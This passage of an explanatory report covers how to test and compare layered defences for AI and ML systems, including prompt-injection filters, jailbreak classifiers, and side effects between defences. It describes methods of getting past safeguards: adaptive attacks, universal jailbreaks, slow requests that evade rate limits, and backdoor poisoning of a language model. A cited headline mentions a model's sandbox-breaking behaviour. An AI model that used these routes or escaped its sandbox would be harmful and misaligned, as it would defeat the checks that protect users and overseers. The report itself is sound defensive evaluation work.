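Few companies install every control at once. A company that could install only two and relied on the first table would choose budget controls, then add the login check to cover the remaining six findings. Every row would appear covered, but anyone who sent requests slowly could still try jailbreaks or ask for stored credentials.

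The gap could also open later, if the company raises the rate limit for a large customer. Its staff think of the limit as a way to control costs, so they would have no reason to test for leaks again. Maiorano warns that when a plan simply matches controls to threats, removing a rate limit can bring back a risk that nobody had connected with it.

The pair that this company chose isn't even in the table. Counting the budget controls as one, the fully defended server has four controls, which can be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and Maiorano tested four of them. A full factorial test covers all 16. It gives a result for whichever set a company can afford, and it measures interactions, meaning how far the effect of one control depends on another. For controls A and B, the interaction is

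$$I = (y_A - y_{AB}) - (y_0 - y_B)$$

where y is the attack success rate with the controls in the subscript switched on, and y₀ is the rate with neither. The first bracket is what B prevents when A is already in place, and the second is what B prevents alone. If the two are equal, B is worth the same either way and I is zero.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, tested such combinations on teams of AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. One control was a stack of ten guardrails, and the other was an advisor, an extra agent that reviews the team's decisions. These are the results for a plant that starts in a steady state:

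| Attack success rate | Neither | Advisor only | Guardrails only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26.4% | 18.1% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.1% |

Tested alone, the guardrails appear to lower the attack success rate by about 5 percentage points with either model. When the advisor is also present, they lower it by 16.7 points with GPT-5.4-mini but raise it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. A table with one column per control would not have shown either of the results with the advisor.

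However, each cell contains only 72 sessions. The fall from 18.1 to 1.4 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the interactions are less certain because each depends on four noisy rates. The interaction is 11.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, with a standard error of about 8.5, and −14.7 points for Claude, with a standard error of about 11. The GPT-5.4-mini interaction would need roughly 170 sessions per cell to reach twice its standard error. Lee and colleagues say that the largest effects need confirming with repeated runs.

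Testing defences in combination can make a partial rollout much easier to plan. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports such tests for three layers. Attacks succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time with all three layers and 22.4 per cent with the best pair, so a company that can install only two knows which two to choose and how much protection it gives up. The full set also wrongly blocked 4.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 6.9 and 7.4 per cent for two of the pairs. Tests of single layers would not have shown that adding a third layer to those pairs reduces false positives.

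Tests of which defence stops which threat are rare. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection. The developers of 16 measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating parts, but only one evaluation covered every subset of layers.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also show that a stage's measured effect depends on how it is switched off, so a matrix could credit the same stage with very different figures. They ran 25,000 prompts through their own gateway and switched off the stage that judges borderline inputs. Treating those inputs as allowed changed 674 of the gateway's decisions. Leaving them unresolved, so that the gateway blocked most of them by default, changed 135. Using the gateway's normal fallback for a missing stage changed 12.

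They then left the stage running but fixed its answer, first to "malicious" and then to "harmless". The gateway's decisions differed between the two versions on only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Its other rules decided the rest, so replacing the stage with a much stronger classifier made hardly any difference. A buyer who saw the figure of 674 might have paid for that upgrade.

Each added control doubles the number of combinations. Maiorano's budget controls are really three separate controls, which makes six in all and 64 combinations. Testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of these, as Maiorano suggests. Plackett–Burman designs, one of the options mentioned, are a poor way to look for interactions because they can confuse the effect of one control with the joint effect of two others.

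A full factorial test would not have corrected the misleading zeros either, because every combination with a rate limit would have interrupted the probes in the same way. Splitting the budget controls into three would have shown that the rate limit caused the zeros, but only a slower test would have revealed that a patient attacker could get through.

### A cell describes the attack that filled it

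An effectiveness cell shows how well a defence worked against particular attacks on a particular system. Researchers working on image classifiers used to read such results as properties of the defence itself, an easy mistake that set them back.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with evidence of robustness against white-box attackers. The standard attacks of the time relied on the gradient, which shows how small changes to an image affect the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, so these attacks failed even though images that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Under these attacks, four of the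 defences, tested without added adversarial training, had 0 per cent accuracy.

Maiorano's rate limit is a cruder example of the same problem, because the test stopped working there too and the result looked like protection. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, for image defences, withstanding attacks that ignore the defence is "necessary but not sufficient".

Language-model defences that do well on fixed tests can still fail against attacks adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with strong adaptive attacks and found none robust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences with the best results on fixed tests still let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive attacks. This comparison somewhat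 exaggerates the gap, because the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40, chosen because they were vulnerable.

An adaptive test also covers only the attacks it includes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards with attackers who knew about each one. A guard model cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 74 to 3 per cent, but another family succeeded 19 per cent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the combination of defences, attacker and target model. A company that entered the 3 per cent figure under "jailbreak" in its matrix would be badly prepared for the second family.

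Fixed tests are still worth running because they take little effort and their failures are informative. If a control fails a working test against a known attack, it has a weakness, but it may pass only because the test was easy. The nonzero cells in Maiorano's table are therefore more reliable than the zeros. For example, the refusal filter left all nine disclosure findings in place, which is enough to show that it does not stop leaks, even without testing stronger attacks.

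Other companies should not copy any of Maiorano's rates straight into their own matrices. The experiment is one author's work and relies on a scanner whose code is not public. It also uses stand-in servers, which are a poor guide to how often a real model would reveal something. Maiorano reports no false positive rate. Others can check the counts using the released data, and they can use the servers and prompts to repeat the rewording test without the scanner.

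OWASP's advice to record the conditions of every test also applies to each cell in the matrix. For the refusal filter, an accurate entry would be "blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks and 5 of 100 rewordings; fixed prompts, stand-in server, below the rate limit, May 2026". This is longer than a zero, but readers would not mistake it for complete protection.

Testing the retailer's permission limits depends less on the choice of attack. Staff can assume that a hidden instruction has already worked, direct the assistant to open a stranger's record, and see whether the records system refuses. The filter would instead need repeated tests with new attacks.

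## When a defence against one threat worsens another

The tests so far measured how well a defence stops its intended threats, but a defence can also make a system more or less vulnerable to other threats. Adversarial training helps an image classifier resist altered pictures, but can also make it easier to work out whose pictures the classifier learned from. A matrix that covers only evasion would show the benefit and omit the privacy risk.

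### A matrix of side effects

*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) collects published findings on such effects in a matrix of seven defences and eight risks. The defences are adversarial training, outlier removal (dropping unusual training records, which may be poisoned), watermarking and fingerprinting (two ways to prove that someone copied a model), differential privacy, fairness training, and explanations of the model's decisions. The risks are evasion, poisoning, model theft, four attacks on privacy, and discrimination between groups of people.

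Each cell records whether the risk rises or falls as the defence takes effect, or that nobody has studied the pairing. Fourteen of the 56 cells are marked as unstudied, which is clearly better than leaving them blank, but some of the other cells have weak support. Nobody had measured what watermarking does to the four privacy risks, so Duddu, Szyller and Asokan used results on a similar kind of poisoning. This is a reasonable guess because most watermarks work like a planted backdoor, but they marked these cells the same way as measured effects.

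### Predicting an empty cell

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan trace most side effects to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns single records, and they measure it as

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{record } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{record } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

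If a model labels a patient's scan correctly 95 per cent of the time when the scan was in its training data and 40 per cent when it wasn't, the score is the difference, 0.55.

Several factors influence overfitting and memorisation, and each defence and each risk has an arrow for every factor that matters to it. An upward arrow means that the factor and the defence or risk increase together. To predict an empty cell, the reader compares the arrows for each factor that the defence and the risk share. If the arrows point the same way, the risk should rise, and if they point opposite ways, it should fall. If the shared factors lead to different predictions, an expert decides which factor dominates.

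The rule can be tested on the cell that pairs adversarial training with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer for this cell is known, because experiments show that adversarial training makes membership inference easier.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Implied change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
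| Number of rare classes | ↓ | ↑ | Falls |
| Reliance on stable features | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Difference in behaviour on training records and others | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |
| Distance of records from the decision boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Size of the model | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |

Four of the six factors give the wrong answer. The rule works only because an expert knows that membership inference exploits the difference in behaviour, and the arrow for that factor comes from one of the studies that measured the rise. Some arrows also describe conditions instead of effects. For example, adversarial training works better with more data but doesn't add any.

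The rule does better on evasion, where all three shared factors correctly indicate that the risk falls. For discrimination, the only shared factor also indicates a fall, but studies found that the risk rises. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list this among 11 pairings that their rule does not cover.

They tested predictions for two of the 14 empty cells, chosen because they already had the code. The first was that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from a model's outputs. As predicted, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with ten attributes per person and hardly changed with 20 or 30. The second was that explanations would reveal more about the make-up of the training data, such as the share of women. Attackers who saw explanations usually did better than random guessing, but the test didn't compare them with attackers who saw only the model's predictions,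 so it shows that explanations leak information but not that they add to what the model's predictions already leak.

### Adversarial training, risk by risk

Marks for "rises" and "falls" don't show the size of an effect. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) reports some sizes, measured with a software library of the same name that runs attacks and defences for all eight risks in a common format. The paper uses the library to train robust models on several datasets, including CIFAR10 (small photographs) and Census (records of people's income). In the table, ε is the largest alteration the attacker may make.

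| | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, robust | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ε = 0.01 | 83.3% | 80.9% | 23.8% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR10, ε = 0.03 | 83.3% | 70.7% | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR10, ε = 0.10 | 83.3% | 62.7% | 5.2% | 19.3% |
| Census, ε = 0.01 | 82.0% | 82.3% | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| Census, ε = 0.10 | 82.0% | 84.1% | 20.3% | 79.2% |

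Evasion gets harder in every row, but the effect on ordinary accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR10, resisting the largest alterations lowers ordinary accuracy by about 21 points, and the model still gets four in five attacked images wrong. On Census, ordinary accuracy rises slightly. The accuracy loss in Raff and colleagues' cost model could therefore be large, small or negative, depending on the data.

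*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports that all six robust training methods it tested increased the risk of membership inference. The attacker's advantage is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Robust training raised this advantage to as much as 4.5 times its former level on a set of faces, 2 times on pictures of clothing and 3.5 times on CIFAR10.

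A simple attack shows where the extra advantage comes from. The attacker guesses "in the training data" whenever the model labels a picture correctly, so the attacker's advantage is the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. One robust CIFAR10 model was 99 per cent accurate on its training data and 87 per cent on new data, which gives an advantage of 12 points. With equal numbers of both kinds of picture, the attacker is right 56 per cent of the time. The undefended model scored 100 and 95 per cent, an advantage of 5 points. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that robust training makes a model steady around each training picture, but the steadiness doesn't fully carry over to new pictures, so the model depends more on which pictures it was trained on.

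These multiples don't give the absolute risk. A 2-point advantage that grows 4.5-fold is still 9 points. In Amulet's tests, membership inference did not work on a well-trained undefended model trained on celebrity faces, so Waheed and colleagues had to overfit a model deliberately to reproduce the attack. More training data also reduces the risk, according to a proof that Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite, so a company with a small set of medical records has more reason to worry than one with millions of photographs.

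The evidence on fairness is more limited. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes, more so at larger ε, and that rare classes get less robustness. They don't report how large these effects are. Differences between classes, such as cats and lorries, are also not the same as differences between groups of people, so a company would have to measure accuracy for its own customer groups.

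### What Amulet confirmed

One of the empty cells was the effect of adversarial training on attribute inference, which means guessing a hidden trait such as race from a model's outputs. Two shared factors suggested that the training would reduce this risk. But Duddu, Szyller and Asokan warned that a third factor, whose direction they didn't know, would probably decide the outcome. Amulet's tests showed no clear change. On Census, the attacker's accuracy at the strongest setting rose from 58.6 to 60.6 per cent for race and from 65.1 to 67.4 for sex. On LFW, a set of face photographs, the results were inconsistent, and the training had barely made the model robust. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they can't say whether the effect exists.

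The matrix also records that adversarial training makes models easier to steal. Waheed and colleagues found that it often increased fidelity, the share of inputs on which a stolen copy agrees with the original, and suggest that it may raise the risk. But they compared robust models mostly with each other. Fidelity figures for undefended models appear in their separate experiment on outlier removal, and adding them changes the picture:

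| Fidelity of the stolen copy | Undefended | Robust, ε = 0.01 | Robust, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Clothing pictures | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different settings. Still, mild robust training lowered fidelity on all four datasets, and strong training clearly raised it on only two. The 99.7 per cent fidelity is also less alarming because the robust model being copied was itself poor, with accuracy that had dropped to 66 per cent.

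In another test, Waheed and colleagues found that the same cell in a matrix can need different ratings depending on how much data is poisoned. They planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model and trained it with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. With 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, the attack success rate fell from 99 to 2 per cent at the stricter of two privacy settings. With 3,367, it stayed at 99 per cent. A company that tested only one of these amounts would conclude either that differential privacy stops poisoning or that it does nothing.

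Waheed and colleagues link this pattern to the formal guarantee of differential privacy, which weakens as the number of records grows. But the guarantee can't explain why the defence worked against 67 records, because at the stricter setting it already allows ten records to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The protection must have come from how the training worked in practice, so a buyer can't use the guarantee to find where that protection fails.

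Side effects are also common in language models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) made 166 comparisons on 32 defended models, each measuring a risk that the defence did not target. They found a statistically significant change in 128 comparisons (77.1 per cent), usually for the worse. Chance alone would produce only about eight at the usual 5 per cent level, though a significant change can still be small. Some side effects appeared only when the researchers used data-extraction attacks, and not when they asked the model directly for private data. A "no change" entry in a matrix therefore needs a note of how strong the test was.

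### Defences that undo each other

A defence can also weaken another defence. Owners usually watermark a model by planting a backdoor that lets them recognise stolen copies. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so a company that uses both may lose its proof of ownership. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, surveyed all 28 pairs of eight defences and found that half of the pairs had never been studied.

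Def\Con is a quick check for whether two defences conflict. If both act at the same stage, such as during training, it predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because this overwrites the effect of the first. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the first defence, such as watermarking, relies on a weakness that the second removes. On 30 new combinations, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent (the average of its accuracy on pairs that conflict and pairs that don't). The common advice to use one defence per stage scored 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

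The tests used small image models, and Def\Con doesn't account for any loss of ordinary accuracy. It also breaks larger combinations into pairs, so it can't detect a conflict that appears only when three defences are present. Amulet can't detect such conflicts yet either, because it doesn't support two defences that both act during training.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Filters around a model rarely overwrite each other, but they may miss the same attacks. If two filters have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

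$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the share that both miss is 1 per cent plus 9 per cent times ρ, the correlation between their misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 per cent, nearly four times the figure for independent filters. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, the share is 10 per cent.

Two filters that each block 5 per cent of harmless requests will together block 9.75 per cent if their errors are independent, but only 5 per cent if they block the same ones. The best pair would therefore catch different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

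In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of overlap. They work at Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. They collected 279,675 attacks and compared three defences: a check for certain words, a second call to the model to judge the exchange, and a long system prompt with detailed instructions to protect the password.

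Pfister and colleagues sent the same attacks to all three defences. At least one defence blocked 87 per cent of the attacks, but only 14.5 per cent were blocked by all three. The defences caught different attacks, though the way the attacks were selected exaggerates this. The test used the last prompt of each session, and in a winning session that prompt had just got past one of the three defences, so it was unlikely to be blocked by all of them. Even so, three independent defences that together block 87 per cent of attacks would all block the same attack at most about 12 per cent of the time. The measured 14.5 per cent suggests that these defences overlap slightly more than independent ones would.

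Checking with a second call to the model was a surprisingly weak defence. Pfister and colleagues attribute this partly to using the same model for the application and the check, since an attack that works on one is likely to work on the other. A company can make this less likely by using a different model for the check.

To measure how often the defences wrongly block users, Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about how to protect a password. The table gives the share blocked, excluding prompts that the undefended model also refused. The "if independent" column is calculated from the three single rates.

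| | Word check | Second model call | Long system prompt | All three, if independent | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 14% | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 2% | 12% | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 4% | 4% | 31% | 26% |

With GPT-4, the full stack blocked no more of these prompts than the word check alone. Each figure comes from fewer than 60 prompts, so small differences mean little. The choice of prompts matters much more, because the same stack blocked only about 2 per cent of ordinary prompts with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The long system prompt also made GPT-4's typical answer about 15 per cent shorter than it was without any defence, which a count of blocked requests does not show.

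### One score for security and usefulness

Pfister and colleagues combine both sides in a single measure:

$$V = (1-\lambda)Q + \lambda R$$

Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, R is the share of users who finish a session without being blocked, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on users. The scores below are for the harmless prompts that look suspicious. "Best rule" is the highest-scoring of all 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no verdicts into a decision. The last column gives the score with no defence, which follows from the formula.

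| Weight on users (λ) | Block if any defence objects | Block only if all object | Best rule | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Blocking a request when any of the three defences objects works better than blocking only when all three object, until λ reaches about 0.66. At 0.75, blocking on any objection does worse than having no defence. The best rule at that weight is odd because it lets through requests that both the second model call and the long system prompt object to, provided the word check doesn't. It may have come out best partly by chance, since there were 256 rules to choose from and so few harmless prompts.

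The weight λ looks like a matter of taste, but a company can calculate it. If a share p of sessions are attacks, a successful attack costs C_a and a wrongly blocked user costs C_u, the weight that minimises the total cost is

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,C_u}{p\,C_a + (1-p)\,C_u}$$

Suppose, as before, that one in 10,000 of the retailer's emails is an attack, that a successful attack costs $500, and that wrongly blocking a customer costs $2. Then λ is about 0.98. If the Gandalf figures carried over, blocking on any objection would prevent about 4.4 cents of attack losses per email. Wrongly blocking customers would cost about the same if 2 per cent of harmless emails were blocked, but 76 cents per email if 38 per cent were, as happened with the suspicious-looking prompts. The retailer should therefore find out whether its customers' emails resemble those prompts before it adds layers.

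Pfister and colleagues also tried ending a session after three suspicious messages, which stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past all three defences. They estimated the effect on users by assuming that each harmless message has the same independent chance of raising an alarm. In a ten-message session, about one user in a thousand would be locked out if that chance were 2.2 per cent, and two thirds would be if it were 32 per cent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because someone with an innocent question about passwords tends to ask several.

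### What the matrix has to include

A matrix can show a defence's side effects only if it has columns for risks that the defence doesn't target. The entries below come from the work described in this section, including the 2023 survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan.

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Data reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Falls; 33% of attacked images wrong, down from 76% (CIFAR10, ε = 0.01) | Specially designed poisons can still work | Rises; attacker's advantage up to 4.5 times as large | Rises; size not given |
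| Differential privacy | Usually rises; one study disagrees | Falls with 67 poisoned records, unchanged with 3,367 | Falls | Falls |
| Outlier removal | Falls | Falls | Rises for the remaining records | Not tested (2023) |

A matrix needs to mark predicted effects differently from "no change" and "not tested". Combinations of defences also need their own entries, listing the attacks and harmless requests used to test them. For the three Gandalf defences together, the entry would be "87 per cent of attacks blocked, 38 per cent of suspicious-looking harmless prompts blocked". Readers could not work out those figures from a separate row for each defence.

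The retailer's table also needs a correction. It listed the effect of screening the email archive on ordinary customers as "none", but screening is a form of outlier removal, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that outlier removal can discard too many records from minority groups. Emails from customers who write in a second language may look unusual, and an assistant retrained without them could serve those customers worse. The retailer should enter "not tested" until it has checked whose emails the screening removes.

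## How frontier AI developers match safeguards to misuse threats

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have to plan for users who want to kill large numbers of people, as well as for threats like the retailer's stolen refunds and leaked addresses. They make one set of choices for millions of users. They publish their reasoning mostly in prose, but they pair attackers with safeguards much as a matrix does.

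### The industry's classes of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has published a report on how its members try to prevent severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers first test whether a model could enable such harm, and a model that crosses the threshold needs extra safeguards. The report sorts these safeguards into classes and gives the known limits of each.

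| Class | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Filtering training data; removing knowledge after training | Medicine and defence need much of the same knowledge; the model may infer what is missing; fine-tuning or text in a prompt can put it back |
| Training the model to refuse | Examples of refusals; feedback from people or other models | Jailbreaks get past it; a few dozen harmful examples can undo it; the model may start refusing ordinary medical questions |
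| Detecting and blocking misuse | Classifiers; human review | Classifiers can miss misuse spread over many steps or accounts; human review is slow and intrudes on privacy |
| Restricting access | Identity checks; levels of access; staged release | Legitimate researchers face more obstacles and give up some privacy |

A further class covers help for outside defenders, such as warnings to governments.

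The Forum compares costs within only one of its five classes, detection methods, and only in words. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, cost the least to run. Classifiers trained for the purpose cost more, and general language models prompted to act as classifiers often cost the most. The order differs for setup, since prompting an existing model is easy and training a classifier takes time. These entries are ordinal in Stevens's terms.

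The report says developers rely more on safeguards added after training than on removing knowledge from the model, because they can implement and assess those safeguards more reliably. That is a reason to trust the measurements, but it doesn't mean the safeguards protect better, and the report does not rank the classes by strength. It also says developers choose safeguards according to the attacker, the deployment and how much risk they will accept, so a comparison has to start from a particular attacker.

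### A novice who wants a biological weapon

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assumes the attacker is an individual or small group with modest resources who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic puts the attacker's training at about the level of an undergraduate science degree. It gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It would probably take many chemical attacks to do as much damage, which would give authorities a chance to detect them.

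Anthropic decides which models need strong protection by measuring how much they would help someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for doing so, and Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent, while those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical errors, and the result was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. Anthropic applied its stronger protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. This was sensible, since the score was 63 plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the true multiple could be anywhere from 2 to 3.

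Anthropic's main protection is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material in real time. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, searches the dark web for jailbreaks being sold, vets the users it exempts from the filters, and guards the model's weights. It had also planned to rely on reviewing conversations afterwards, but gave this lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on.

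Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and especially those that leave the quality of the answers intact. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model stupid, matters much less under this threat model. Set out as a matrix, the report's main judgements are these:

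| Attacker | Main safeguards | Anthropic's judgement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers, searches for jailbreaks, repairs | The likeliest route, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| Novice who finds or buys a secret one | The same, plus a bounty of up to $45,000 for reporting it | Less likely |
| Someone who abuses an exemption from the classifiers | Vetting, monitoring, watching for stolen access keys | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
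| Thief who wants the weights | Security around the weights | Very hard for most attackers, but not for sophisticated insiders or states |
| Expert-backed team designing a new weapon | Tracking what the model can do | Low risk, with substantial uncertainty |

The evidence for the top row is that Anthropic had learned of no public universal jailbreak since introducing the classifiers in May 2025, although more than 100 hackers a month were looking for jailbreaks through its bounty programme. It had earlier predicted that such a jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. But the jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped.

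Limiting an attacker to getting help one day in ten would offer little protection if a single day were enough, because an attacker could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. The argument depends on novices needing new advice each time their work goes wrong. Anthropic says it is unsure whether one long session could substantially help a novice, and that it would be less confident in its safeguards if so.

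The safeguards were not built to stop the attackers in the bottom two rows. Anthropic does not claim that its security would keep out a state. It had not extended the classifiers to expert-backed teams, partly because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help them enough. It also feared that blocking everything such a team might ask would obstruct useful biology, and it was unsure whether any version of the block would do society more good than harm.

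The middle row was incomplete. The February report lists exemptions for up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, for US government users with security clearances, and for a few hundred others. In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' traffic had run without the biology classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The published list doesn't mention contractors, though Anthropic redacted parts of that section. A matrix cell can therefore mislead readers about where a filter is switched on, even if it correctly describes how well the filter works.

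OpenAI also filters for biological misuse in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, quotes OpenAI's description of the first stage as a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology. Only biology-related content goes to a second check that uses more compute. The first stage of Anthropic's newer system looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising an attack, so OpenAI's first stage may miss less, but it also has to send harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

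### How the bottom row changed in six months

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the model could give significant help to a malicious actor, and cites US intelligence findings that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. In February, Anthropic had doubted that blocking so much biology was worthwhile, but by the summer it was doing so and citing attackers far more sophisticated than novices.

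A user whose query is blocked gets an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 5. A false positive therefore does less harm than a plain refusal would, so Anthropic can use a stricter filter. The block was still a serious loss for biologists, and in August Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow more health and educational questions. In its tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology queries went to the weaker model. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked.

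Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

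If the two reductions measure the same thing, Fable now blocks about 9 per cent as many biology requests as it did at launch. But both figures are changes, so calculating a false positive rate would require a starting rate. Professional biologists can instead apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The matrix therefore needs two entries for this model, one for general users and one for vetted users.

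### What the classifiers cost

The first Constitutional Classifiers required 23.7 per cent more computation and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier prototype refused far too much. In the successor, a probe monitors every conversation with almost no added computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

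Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions by paying people to try to jailbreak them into answering eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing overhead (last generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
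|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (the successor) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the bottom row is a percentage of the old filter's overhead, so entering it in a cost column as "3.5 per cent extra computing" would overstate the new filter's overhead. If the previous-generation system in this test had the same overhead as the original, its successor adds about 0.8 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

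The refusal figures are also easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues compare the successor's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the original's 0.38 per cent, a fall of almost nine tenths. The last-generation system in their comparison refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes the fall about a third. Two of the other versions refused less than the successor. These rates cover all refused traffic, including any requests that deserved refusal, so the false positive rate is slightly lower.

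The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness, which depends on a single jailbreak. If the successor were no more robust than the last generation, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The test conditions also changed, because the systems protected different Claude models and the bounty terms and questions were revised. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

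Two results support the design more directly. The probe and the separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, and pairing them let fewer attacks through. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, as Anthropic's threat model assumes. Two attacks of the kind that got past the old system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. But the size of the drop varied widely between the two attacks, so a future attack might do less damage.

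### Removing hacking material from an open model

The Chinese developer Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, so it could not rely on a filter. Instead, it tried to limit what the model knew. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

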